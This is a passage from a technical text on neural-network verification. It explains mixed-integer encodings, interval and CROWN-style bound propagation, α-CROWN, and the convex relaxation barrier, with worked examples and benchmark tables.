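Marabou succeeded the original Reluplex program, which relied on a modified version of GLPK, an open-source linear-programming solver. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the first Marabou reimplemented Reluplex from scratch, with its own linear-programming engine and limited support for network-level reasoning. That limit was a handicap because some of the best bounds that are quick to compute come from working through the layers in order, and a tableau is a flat collection of equations that doesn't record which layer feeds which. The 2024 paper describes the system that grew out of this first version and compares its speed with that of an early release.

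Marabou also splits late, and it extends the method beyond ReLUs. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) lists it as supporting max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values, and the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. König also tested the limits of the approach by running five verifiers on image classifiers from the research literature, with one processor core and one hour per instance. Each pixel could change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

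| Verifier | Digit images solved (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10 images solved (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |

Classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, are generally harder to verify than those for handwritten digits. Marabou solved 20 digit instances that none of the other four could, but it solved no CIFAR-10 instances that the others could not. It was the only one of the five that could run on networks with both ReLUs and max-pooling, where it solved 5 of 500 instances.

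These results come from older tools with default settings, so they don't measure the best that Marabou can do today. Still, they suggest that simplex with late splitting becomes less competitive as networks grow. α,β-CROWN, which König tested on a GPU with the same time limit, solved 2,247 of the digit instances and 1,828 of the CIFAR-10 instances. Marabou did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026, although its developers contributed the benchmark on sheared digits.

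### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe an unstable neuron with bounds l and u in this form, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

With δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z. The third becomes a ≤ u, which already holds. With δ = 0, the third constraint forces a = 0, and the fourth becomes a ≤ z − l, which always holds when a = 0. The encoding therefore matches the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons need no δ because they are already linear.

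The solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Multiplying the third constraint by −l and the fourth by u, both positive numbers, and adding them makes δ cancel:

(u − l)·a ≤ u(z − l).

This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, are already in the encoding, so relaxing δ gives exactly the triangle.

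The relaxation is enough to prove Q, the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5, so the solver can stop after one linear program. The constraints a ≥ 0 give N ≥ 0, and the constraints a ≥ z give N ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Averaging the two gives N ≥ x1, so the margin of Q is at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

P takes longer. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding these gives N ≤ x1 + 2, and the relaxed maximum is 3. One solution that reaches it is x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5 and both δ equal to 0.75, so each neuron is three-quarters on. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the solver has to branch, which means fixing a δ to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in the other:

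1. With δ1 = 0, the maximum is 2. This is below 2.5, so the solver can close the branch without deciding δ2.
2. With δ1 = 1, the maximum is still 3, now at x1 = x2 = 1, and the solver has to fix δ2 as well.
3. With δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 0, the maximum is 2.
4. With δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 1, the maximum is 2.

Including the first relaxation, the search solves five linear programs, one more than if it had listed every pattern. The method saves work on larger networks. If a network has 300 unstable neurons and the solver closes a branch after fixing one of them, it has dealt with 2²⁹⁹ patterns at once.

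### Why l and u decide the running time

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, so loose bounds never change the final answer, but they do affect how many branches the solver has to open to reach it. With l = −4 and u = 4, the first relaxation of P gives a maximum of 5 instead of 3. With a generic constant of 1,000 in place of real bounds, it gives 1,001, which gives almost no information about the network. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi this kind of encoding, though an optimiser may tighten some of the limits on its own.

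Good bounds also remove variables. If they show that a neuron is stable, it needs no δ, so the solver has one fewer variable to branch on. In the digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, the solver needed a δ for fewer than one neuron in 150 on average.

Computing the bounds takes time as well. Interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each z, takes almost no time but gives loose bounds in deep networks. Linear programs that minimise and maximise z over the relaxed earlier layers give much tighter bounds, but each neuron needs two of them. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only where tighter bounds could still help, skipping neurons that the intervals already show to be stable.

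Their experiments, published in 2017 and at a conference in 2019, improved the reputation of mixed-integer programming in this field. In the Reluplex comparison, Gurobi had failed on most queries about networks with 300 ReLUs. With tight bounds, the same general approach gave exact answers for networks with thousands of ReLUs. It could be used to count exactly how many test images had a harmful perturbation, whereas earlier work had only a lower limit on that number from an attack and an upper limit from a loose bound.

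Verification time also grew far more slowly than in the worst case, where it doubles with each unstable neuron. Of the two digit classifiers with identical architecture, the one with 425 more unstable neurons took 39 times as long, compared with 2⁴²⁵ times in the worst case, although two networks are too few to establish a general rule.

### When an exact solver is still the right choice

Fast bounds combined with splitting on GPUs have replaced exact solvers as the general tool for large networks, but the strongest verifiers still include an exact solver. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses the mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, also includes a mixed-integer solver, and Bright can pass subproblems to one. In this role, the solver gets good values of l and u from a faster method and handles a problem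 with few unstable neurons left.

A mixed-integer solver is also a good choice when the user needs an exact value as well as a yes-or-no answer. A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop as soon as its lower bound on the margin is positive, which for P might be at 0.1. A mixed-integer solver can continue to the true minimum of 0.5 and return an input where the network reaches it. Engineers can use this to find the worst output of a controller or the smallest harmful change to an image. If time runs out, the solver still has its best example and its best bound, and the true value lies between the bound and the value at that example. Researchers who design faster bounds also need exact values to measure how loose their methods are.

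Some input regions also suit an exact solver better than a fast one. Many fast methods work best on boxes, where each input varies independently. A mixed-integer program can include any linear constraint, such as requiring several inputs to add up to 1. It can also restrict a yes-or-no input to exactly 0 or 1, which rules out counterexamples with values in between.

Rounding can still affect an exact solver's answers. Computing the intermediate bounds and counting the unstable neurons helps in deciding whether to use one. With a few dozen unstable neurons, an exact solver will often finish quickly. With several hundred, it may take minutes or run out of time, depending on how tight the bounds are. With many thousands, it is unlikely to finish unless the relaxation already proves the property.

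## Computing bounds by propagation: intervals, zonotopes and CROWN

Bound propagation supplies the intermediate bounds that exact solvers need, and it can bound the margin itself on networks too large for those solvers. It works through the layers with the same additions and multiplications that run the network, so it needs no linear-programming solver and runs well on a GPU. However, it is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a property that holds.

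### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the values a that enter a layer lie between l and u. Their intervals have centres c = (l + u)/2 and radii r = (u − l)/2. For a layer z = Wa + b,

centre of z = Wc + b, radius of z = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The second formula holds because moving input j by at most rⱼ shifts a weighted sum by at most |wⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case all the shifts point the same way. The ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and the next layer starts from there.

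In the example network N, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, which gives the exact range [−2, 2] for each. After the ReLUs, each range is [0, 2], and adding them gives [0, 4]. For P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. For Q, the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5, IBP combines N ≥ 0 with x1 ≤ 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.5. The true minimum margin is 0.5 for both properties, but IBP proves neither because its lower bounds are negative.

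N could reach 4 only if both neurons output 2, but the first does so only at the input (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). IBP misses this conflict because it records how large each neuron can be but not that both depend on x2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same two sums to show that the error occurs in linear layers, even without ReLUs. The sum z1 + z2 equals 2·x1, which never exceeds 2, but adding the two intervals gives an upper bound of 4.

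The error compounds with depth. If a network applied the weights of N ten times in a row, without any ReLUs, each layer would double the IBP radius, for a total factor of 1,024. Two of these layers together only double each input, so ten layers would multiply the true range by 32, and the IBP intervals would be 32 times too wide.

### Deriving the CROWN bound

CROWN avoids much of this loss by expressing the margin as a linear function of the network's input before substituting any numbers, so terms that share an input can cancel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the method for ReLUs and smooth activation functions in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

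CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ a ≤ s(z − l), where s = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the ReLU. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no approximation.

Suppose the margin is f = Σ cᵢaᵢ + d, where the aᵢ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. To bound f from below, CROWN needs a lower bound on each term cᵢaᵢ, and the sign of cᵢ determines which line provides it:

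- If cᵢ ≥ 0, the term is smallest when aᵢ is small, so CROWN uses the lower line: cᵢaᵢ ≥ cᵢαᵢzᵢ.
- If cᵢ < 0, the term is smallest when aᵢ is large, so CROWN uses the upper line: cᵢaᵢ ≥ cᵢsᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ).

Let gᵢ be the resulting coefficient of zᵢ, which is cᵢαᵢ in the first case and cᵢsᵢ in the second. Adding up the terms gives

f ≥ Σ gᵢzᵢ + d′, where d′ = d − Σ cᵢsᵢlᵢ, and the last sum covers only the neurons with cᵢ < 0.

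Each zᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, zᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ. Substituting this makes the coefficient of aⱼ equal to Σ gᵢWᵢⱼ and adds Σ gᵢbᵢ to the constant. The bound now has the same form as at the start but refers to one layer earlier. CROWN repeats the two steps until it reaches the input:

f(x) ≥ A·x + B for every x in the region.

Every step replaces a term with something no larger, so the final bound is sound as long as every l and u is valid. The rest is easy, because a linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x̂, each input moves by ε in the direction that lowers its own term, and the minimum is

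L = A·x̂ + B − ε·Σ|Aᵢ|.

If the sides of the box differ in length, each input has its own ε. For a Euclidean ball, the length of the vector A replaces the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Applying the same procedure to −f bounds f from above.

### P and Q with CROWN

Both neurons of N have l = −2 and u = 2, so s = 0.5 and the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1.

The margin of P is 2.5 − a1 − a2. Both coefficients are negative, so CROWN uses the upper line twice:

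2.5 − N ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1.

The input x2 has cancelled out. At x1 = 1 the bound is −0.5. This is better than the −1.5 from IBP but still too low to prove P. The slopes α don't appear in the calculation, so no choice of α could improve the bound.

The margin of Q is a1 + a2 − x1 + 0.5. Here the coefficients of the neurons are positive, and the lower lines give

N − x1 + 0.5 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5.

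The minimum over the box is 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. This is −0.5 when both slopes are 0 or both are 1. When both are 0.5, the two inputs cancel and the bound is +0.5, which is the true minimum and proves Q.

### The algorithm and its intermediate bounds

In N, interval arithmetic gave l and u exactly, because the neurons are linear functions of the input. In a deeper network, every later layer needs intermediate bounds too. CROWN computes them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output of a shorter network:

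1. Compute l and u for the first hidden layer with the interval formula.
2. Classify each neuron in that layer as always on, always off or unstable. Set s and choose α for the unstable ones.
3. For each neuron in the next layer, start from its row of weights and its bias, and substitute backward to the input with the sign rule. Do this once for a lower bound and once for an upper bound.
4. Minimise the first linear function over the input region and maximise the second. The results are l and u for that neuron.
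5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining hidden layer.
6. Substitute backward from the margin in the same way and compute L. If L is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

To see what step 3 gains, suppose N feeds another neuron, a3 = ReLU(N − 3). The true maximum of N is 2, so this neuron is always off. IBP bounds N between 0 and 4. This bound allows the pre-activation N − 3 to reach 1, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. CROWN gives N ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the pre-activation is never positive. The neuron is therefore stable, and its relaxation adds no error to later bounds.

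### What each method costs

For a network with m layers of n neurons, IBP takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, on the order of mn² multiplications. According to Li and colleagues, a single backward substitution from one margin takes about as long as a backward pass for computing a gradient.

Most of CROWN's computation goes into the intermediate bounds. It runs a separate backward substitution from each neuron through all the earlier layers, so a network with m layers of n neurons takes on the order of m²n³ operations. This is roughly mn times as many as IBP, where mn is the number of neurons. For an ACAS Xu network the factor would be in the hundreds, but a GPU handles all the neurons in a layer together, which makes the difference in running time much smaller.

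| Method | Work | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | mn² | Two numbers per neuron |
| One backward pass, with intermediate bounds from IBP | mn² per margin | One row of coefficients per margin |
| CROWN for all layers | m²n³ | A matrix of coefficients between two layers |
| Forward propagation of zonotopes | m²n³ if most neurons are unstable | A column of coefficients for each input and each unstable neuron so far |

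Memory often runs out before time does. Between two layers of 20,000 neurons each, the coefficient matrix has 400 million entries and takes up 1.6 GB at 32-bit precision. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, CROWN needed 26.8 GB to bound 2,048 inputs in a single batch on a network with 4,096 input neurons and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The first weight matrix alone took up about 4 GB. They also tried splitting only the stored weights across two GPUs and reassembling each matrix when it was needed. On wide networks, this lowered peak memory by 34–39% and left the bounds bit-for-bit identical.

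### Fast-Lin, the Wong–Kolter dual, zonotopes and DeepPoly

Several groups arrived at nearly the same bounds from different starting points. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, the direct predecessor of CROWN. Fast-Lin is CROWN with α = s, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The slope is then the same whichever line the sign rule selects, so the lower and upper bounds on a neuron share all their coefficients and differ only in the constant. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines because a single backward substitution then yields both bounds.

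Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the linear program obtained by replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle. Every minimising linear program has a dual, which is a maximising program, and any permitted values of the dual variables give a lower bound on the original minimum. Reasonable dual values are therefore enough, and neither program has to be solved. Wong and Kolter showed that evaluating the dual takes one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The pass has one free variable between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which is the slope α of CROWN's lower line. They also fixed it at s. Weng and colleagues point out that the two methods then compute identical bounds for every layer.

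The dual view also shows that, with given intermediate bounds, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. The best slopes match it because, by linear programming duality, the best values of the dual variables reach the minimum of the original program. On N, CROWN already reaches the linear program's values, −0.5 for P and, with slopes of 0.5, +0.5 for Q.

Zonotopes carry the dependence on shared inputs forward instead of recovering it backward. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In N, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The pre-activations are then e1 + e2 and e1 − e2, with no loss. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent the triangle. DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier from 2018, encloses the ReLU in the band between the two parallel lines of slope s and adds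 a new symbol for the position within the band:

a1 = z1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3, a2 = z2/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.

The sum is N = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which lies between x1 and x1 + 2. This gives −0.5 for P and +0.5 for Q, the same as Fast-Lin. The two methods agree for every feed-forward ReLU network, because the band has the same two edges as Fast-Lin's pair of lines, and setting each new symbol independently to its worst value is equivalent to using the sign rule to choose the worse edge for each neuron. Wong and Kolter's procedure for the intermediate bounds does the same arithmetic. It sends forward one vector for each input and one for each unstable neuron, and these vectors correspond to the noise symbols. Wong and Kolter called this procedure the part of their method that scales worst, and considered it infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs.

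DeepPoly (2019) closely resembles CROWN but comes from abstract interpretation, a general theory of program analysis. In that theory, one picks a family of simple sets, such as intervals or zonotopes, and defines a rule for each operation that turns a set of possible inputs into a set containing all possible outputs. DeepPoly's sets give each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, and the method substitutes these bounds backward to the input. For ReLUs, it chooses between slopes 0 and 1 by the area rule that Zhang and colleagues also proposed, so it computes the same bounds as CROWN except where the rule leaves a tie. For smooth activation functions, the two methods choose different linear bounds.

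| Method | Below an unstable ReLU | Above it | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | u | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong–Kolter, DeepZ | sz | s(z − l) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| CROWN with the area rule, DeepPoly | 0 or z | s(z − l) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

### Why no fixed slope is best

Under the area rule, the lower line has the slope α that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u > |l| and at α = 0 if u < |l|. When u = |l|, as in N, every slope gives the same area, and Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1. With that choice CROWN fails to prove Q, although the older Fast-Lin succeeds.

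For some claims about N, another slope gives a better bound. Each claim below is true, with a minimum margin of 0.5. The table shows the lower bound when both neurons have the same slope.

| Claim | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N ≥ −0.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| N ≥ x1 − 0.5 (Q) | −0.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 |
| N ≥ 2·x1 − 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | **0.5** |

The bounds l and u are the same in all three rows, so a rule based only on them cannot give the right slope in every row. The right slope depends on how the errors of the different neurons combine in the margin. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to the property being verified.

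The first row also shows that CROWN with a fixed slope can be looser than IBP. IBP uses the fact that no ReLU output is negative and proves N ≥ −0.5, whereas a lower line with α = 1 allows both outputs to fall to −2. Both methods are sound, so a verifier can run both and keep the higher bound.

### Sigmoid, tanh, softmax and general networks

Nothing in the backward substitution requires a ReLU. It works for any activation function that fits between two lines on [l, u]. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, curving upward (convex) for negative z and downward (concave) for positive z, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

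- If l ≥ 0, the straight line between the two end points lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it.
- If u ≤ 0, the straight line between the end points lies above the curve, and any tangent lies below it.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. A binary search finds d. If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the line between the end points serves instead.

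For tanh on [−1, 1], the upper line touches the curve at about x = 0.46, has a slope of about 0.82 and lies at most 0.11 above the curve. Zhang and colleagues' program took 60 seconds per image with tanh and 49 seconds with ReLUs on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer.

Products need a different kind of bound, because they have two inputs. If x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

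xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

Three similar inequalities give another lower bound and two upper bounds. Products occur in models of physical motion and in transformer attention layers, which multiply computed values by each other.

Attention also uses softmax, which turns scores zᵢ into positive weights exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ) that add up to 1. A verifier can bound it by bounding the exponentials, the sum and the division, but the result depends heavily on how the formula is written. If there are two scores, each between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic on this formula bounds the first weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The bound is loose because z₁ occurs in both the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated. The equivalent formula 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)) contains z₁ only once and gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88. This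 problem rarely arises for classifiers, because a final softmax doesn't change the order of the scores and the verifier can leave it out.

auto_LiRPA, short for "automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", extends the method from plain stacks of layers to any computation graph. Such a graph has a node for each elementary operation and an edge wherever one operation uses the result of another. As Li and colleagues describe the algorithm, it starts at the output and moves towards the input, and each type of operation has its own rule for linear bounds. When several later nodes use the same value, the program waits for the coefficients from all of them and adds them up before it continues. Q shows why the addition matters. The input x1 affects the margin through the two neurons and also directly, with coefficients α1, α2 and −1. Only their sum, α1 + α2 − 1, reveals that the three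 effects can cancel.

The auto_LiRPA library can also bound derivatives. It adds nodes to the graph that compute the gradient by the chain rule, then propagates bounds through the larger graph as usual. Engineers need this for continuous-time systems, where the stability condition depends on the gradient of the function V. According to Ladner and colleagues, auto_LiRPA supplies the bound propagation in α,β-CROWN and supports convolutional, recurrent, residual and transformer networks.

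### How tight the bounds were in 2018

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with exact answers on tiny digit classifiers. For each of 100 test images, they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the largest ε at which Fast-Lin could prove that the network scored the right class above the wrong one. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the average was 0.031. The true average, computed with Reluplex, was 0.078, about 2.5 times as large, but Reluplex took more than 10,000 times as long.

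They also solved a linear program for every neuron, which raised the average only from 0.0309 to 0.0319. So on this network, using parallel lines lowered the average very little, and nearly all of the gap came from relaxing each neuron to a triangle separately. On a larger network, with 1,024 neurons per layer, a linear-programming method certified 0.034 in 21 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin certified 0.031 in 0.16 seconds.

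Zhang and colleagues then ran CROWN with the area rule on the same larger networks, images and target classes, using a single processor core. CROWN raised the average certified ε from 0.0082 to 0.0100 (21%) on a four-layer digit classifier and from 0.0013 to 0.0017 (26%) on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. It took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, at 3.6 against 1.5 seconds per digit and 17 against 9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, probably because it needs separate coefficients for the lower and upper bounds. An older method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, certified an ε of only about 0.00001 on the four-layer network.

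The certified changes were tiny in absolute terms. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0017 is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Fragile networks could be part of the reason, but a comparison with attacks suggests that the main reason was loose bounds. The table combines results from the two papers for digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer.

| Layers | Average ε certified by CROWN | Average smallest harmful change found by an attack | Ratio |
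|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.129 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.148 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.130 | 13 |

The true value lies between the two columns. The attack needed about the same change at every depth, while the certified value fell by more than two-thirds. Unless the attack missed smaller harmful changes in the deeper networks, the bounds became looser with each layer. We would expect this from the algorithm, because errors in the first layer widen the intervals [l, u] in the second, wider intervals push the lines further from the ReLU, and both errors carry into the third layer.

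Width has a smaller effect in the same direction. For two-layer networks, the ratio between the attack's value and Fast-Lin's was 2.6 with 20 neurons per layer and 4.2 with 1,024. Every unstable neuron adds error, and the bound assumes that all the errors reach their worst values together, which seldom happens with real inputs. Weng and colleagues also proved that, when the perturbation is measured by the sum of all pixel changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified value within a factor of about ln n of the true one for every network with n neurons, unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

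Faster but looser intermediate bounds loosen the final bounds much more in deep networks than in shallow ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect when they split the bound computation over two GPUs and replaced CROWN's intermediate bounds with IBP in parts of the network to limit communication. On digit classifiers from an earlier VNN-COMP with 256 neurons per layer, the final bounds did not change noticeably with two layers, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The bounds were still sound, but a lower bound on the margin that is hundreds too low can hardly prove anything.

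## Tightening the bounds without splitting the problem

When the first lower bound L on the margin is zero or negative, it often helps to try raising L for the whole input region before splitting the problem, because each split can double the number of cases. A verifier can raise L by choosing better bounding lines for each ReLU, narrowing the intermediate bounds l and u, or replacing the triangle relaxation with a tighter one.

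### α-CROWN

Because any slope α from 0 to 1 gives CROWN a sound bound, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, could treat the slopes as variables to optimise. Their method later became known as α-CROWN. It works as follows:

1. Choose starting slopes with a quick rule, run CROWN's backward pass and compute L.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every slope. The software that trains neural networks can do this automatically.
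3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises L, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until L is positive or time runs out, and keep the best L found.

For Q, the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5, CROWN's bound is

L = 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

With both slopes at 1, L is −0.5. Lowering either slope reduces the first absolute value, so the gradient of L is −1 in each slope. (The second absolute value has a kink at α1 = α2, where software usually takes its gradient to be zero.) With a step size of 0.25, both slopes move to 0.75, where L = 0, and then to 0.5, where L = 0.5. Both absolute values are zero there, so no other slopes can give a higher L. The search could have stopped earlier, because slopes of 0.7 already give L = 0.1, which proves Q.

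In networks with several layers, slopes from different layers multiply each other, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. The resulting bound may be looser than the best one available, but it is still sound. With l and u fixed, even the best slopes only match the bound from the linear program with triangle relaxations, but Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes on a GPU takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving that program.

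### Beating a linear program with fixed intermediate bounds

In practice α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program, because the slopes also affect l and u in later layers. Suppose N feeds a third neuron with pre-activation z3 = x1 − N, where a stable neuron carries x1 forward as described earlier, and the property is that the third neuron's output a3 stays below 0.4. N is never less than x1, so the third neuron is always off and the true minimum margin is 0.4.

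With lower-bound slopes of 1 for the first two neurons, CROWN bounds z3 between −2 and 1. A linear program built on these bounds uses the triangle whose upper side is a3 ≤ (z3 + 2)/3. The program's other constraints imply that z3 ≤ 0, but the triangle still allows a3 = 2/3 at z3 = 0. The lower bound on the margin is 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, so the proof fails.

α-CROWN recomputes the upper limit on z3 whenever the slopes change. The limit is |α1 + α2 − 1| + |α1 − α2|, which falls from 1 to 0 as both slopes move to 0.5. The third neuron is then stable and a3 = 0, so L rises to 0.4.

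A linear program must keep l and u fixed while it is being solved, because making them variables would make the triangle constraints nonlinear, but it can be solved again with better values. In one example from Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN quickly produced a tighter bound than the original linear program, and a new linear program using α-CROWN's intermediate bounds was slightly tighter still.

Ideally, every intermediate bound would have its own set of slopes. For an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that could mean 75,000 slopes for the intermediate bounds alone. Wang and colleagues share slopes among the neurons of a layer, which would reduce the number to 1,500.

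### The convex relaxation barrier

None of this helps with P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5. Its bound doesn't depend on the slopes, and the intermediate bounds are already exact, so L stays at −0.5.

The triangles let N reach 3 at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1 and each output can be 1.5. For a single neuron, 1.5 is the weighted average of two real cases, z = 2 (output 2) with weight 3/4 and z = −2 (output 0) with weight 1/4. But when one pre-activation of N is 2, the other is 0, so the two neurons can't each have weight 3/4 on z = 2. The triangles constrain each neuron separately, so they don't rule out this combination.

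Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that keep the linear layers exact and enclose each activation function separately between a convex lower function and a concave upper one. They showed that, for ReLU networks, no such method can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU and takes its intermediate bounds from similar linear programs. This limit applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the Wong–Kolter dual. It also applies to α-CROWN, because each of its intermediate bounds is no tighter than the corresponding linear program's.

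Salman and colleagues proved that taking the dual of the original problem, without relaxing the ReLUs first, gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation. The dual weights the violation of each constraint by a multiplier, and once the multipliers are fixed, the minimisation separates into a small problem for each neuron. Each small problem minimises a linear function of z and a, which has the same minimum over the graph of a ReLU as over the triangle around it. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with windows that don't overlap.

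To see how much this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron of several networks. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table shows some results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each percentage is the share of test images that are misclassified or not robust. The last two columns are upper bounds because they count every image the method failed to certify.

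| Training | ε | Range from a mixed-integer solver | Best triangle bound | Wong–Kolter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

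In the first row, the mixed-integer solver proved that at most 13.5% of the images were not robust, while the best triangle bound could only prove that at most 26.4% were not. So for at least 12.9% of the images, the network was robust but the relaxation could not prove it. The best triangle bound took a huge effort to compute. It improved on the Wong–Kolter bound but left most of the gap to the solver's result. In the last row, the gap is small because training had already adapted the network to this kind of bound.

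In a second experiment, on ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε they could certify with the size of the smallest harmful change an attack found. For digit classifiers trained ordinarily or adversarially, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's value, though the attack may have missed smaller harmful changes.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

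The triangle for the first neuron of N uses only the fact that z1 lies between −2 and 2. A tighter relaxation also uses the separate limits on x1 and x2. Since x1 ≤ 1, the sum x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative. It follows that

a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, and similarly a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding the two inequalities gives N ≤ 2, so the lower bound on the margin of P is 0.5, the true minimum, even though each inequality concerns only one neuron. At the input (1, 0), the inequalities limit each output to 1, whereas the triangle allowed 1.5.

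*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) turns this idea into a general method. One of its algorithms passes these inequalities through the network quickly and, in the paper's experiments, outperformed the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so in practice a verifier adds only those that help with the current problem.

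### Relaxing several neurons together

Another approach is to describe the two neurons jointly. Because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, the two pre-activations satisfy

|z1| + |z2| ≤ 2.

This region is a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The axes cut it into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern. Within each triangle both ReLUs are linear, so only the corners matter. At (2, 0) the outputs are (2, 0), at (0, 2) they are (0, 2), and at the other corners and the centre they are (0, 0). All of these satisfy

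a1 + a2 ≤ 2,

so the inequality holds for every input. It proves P at once, again with a margin of 0.5.

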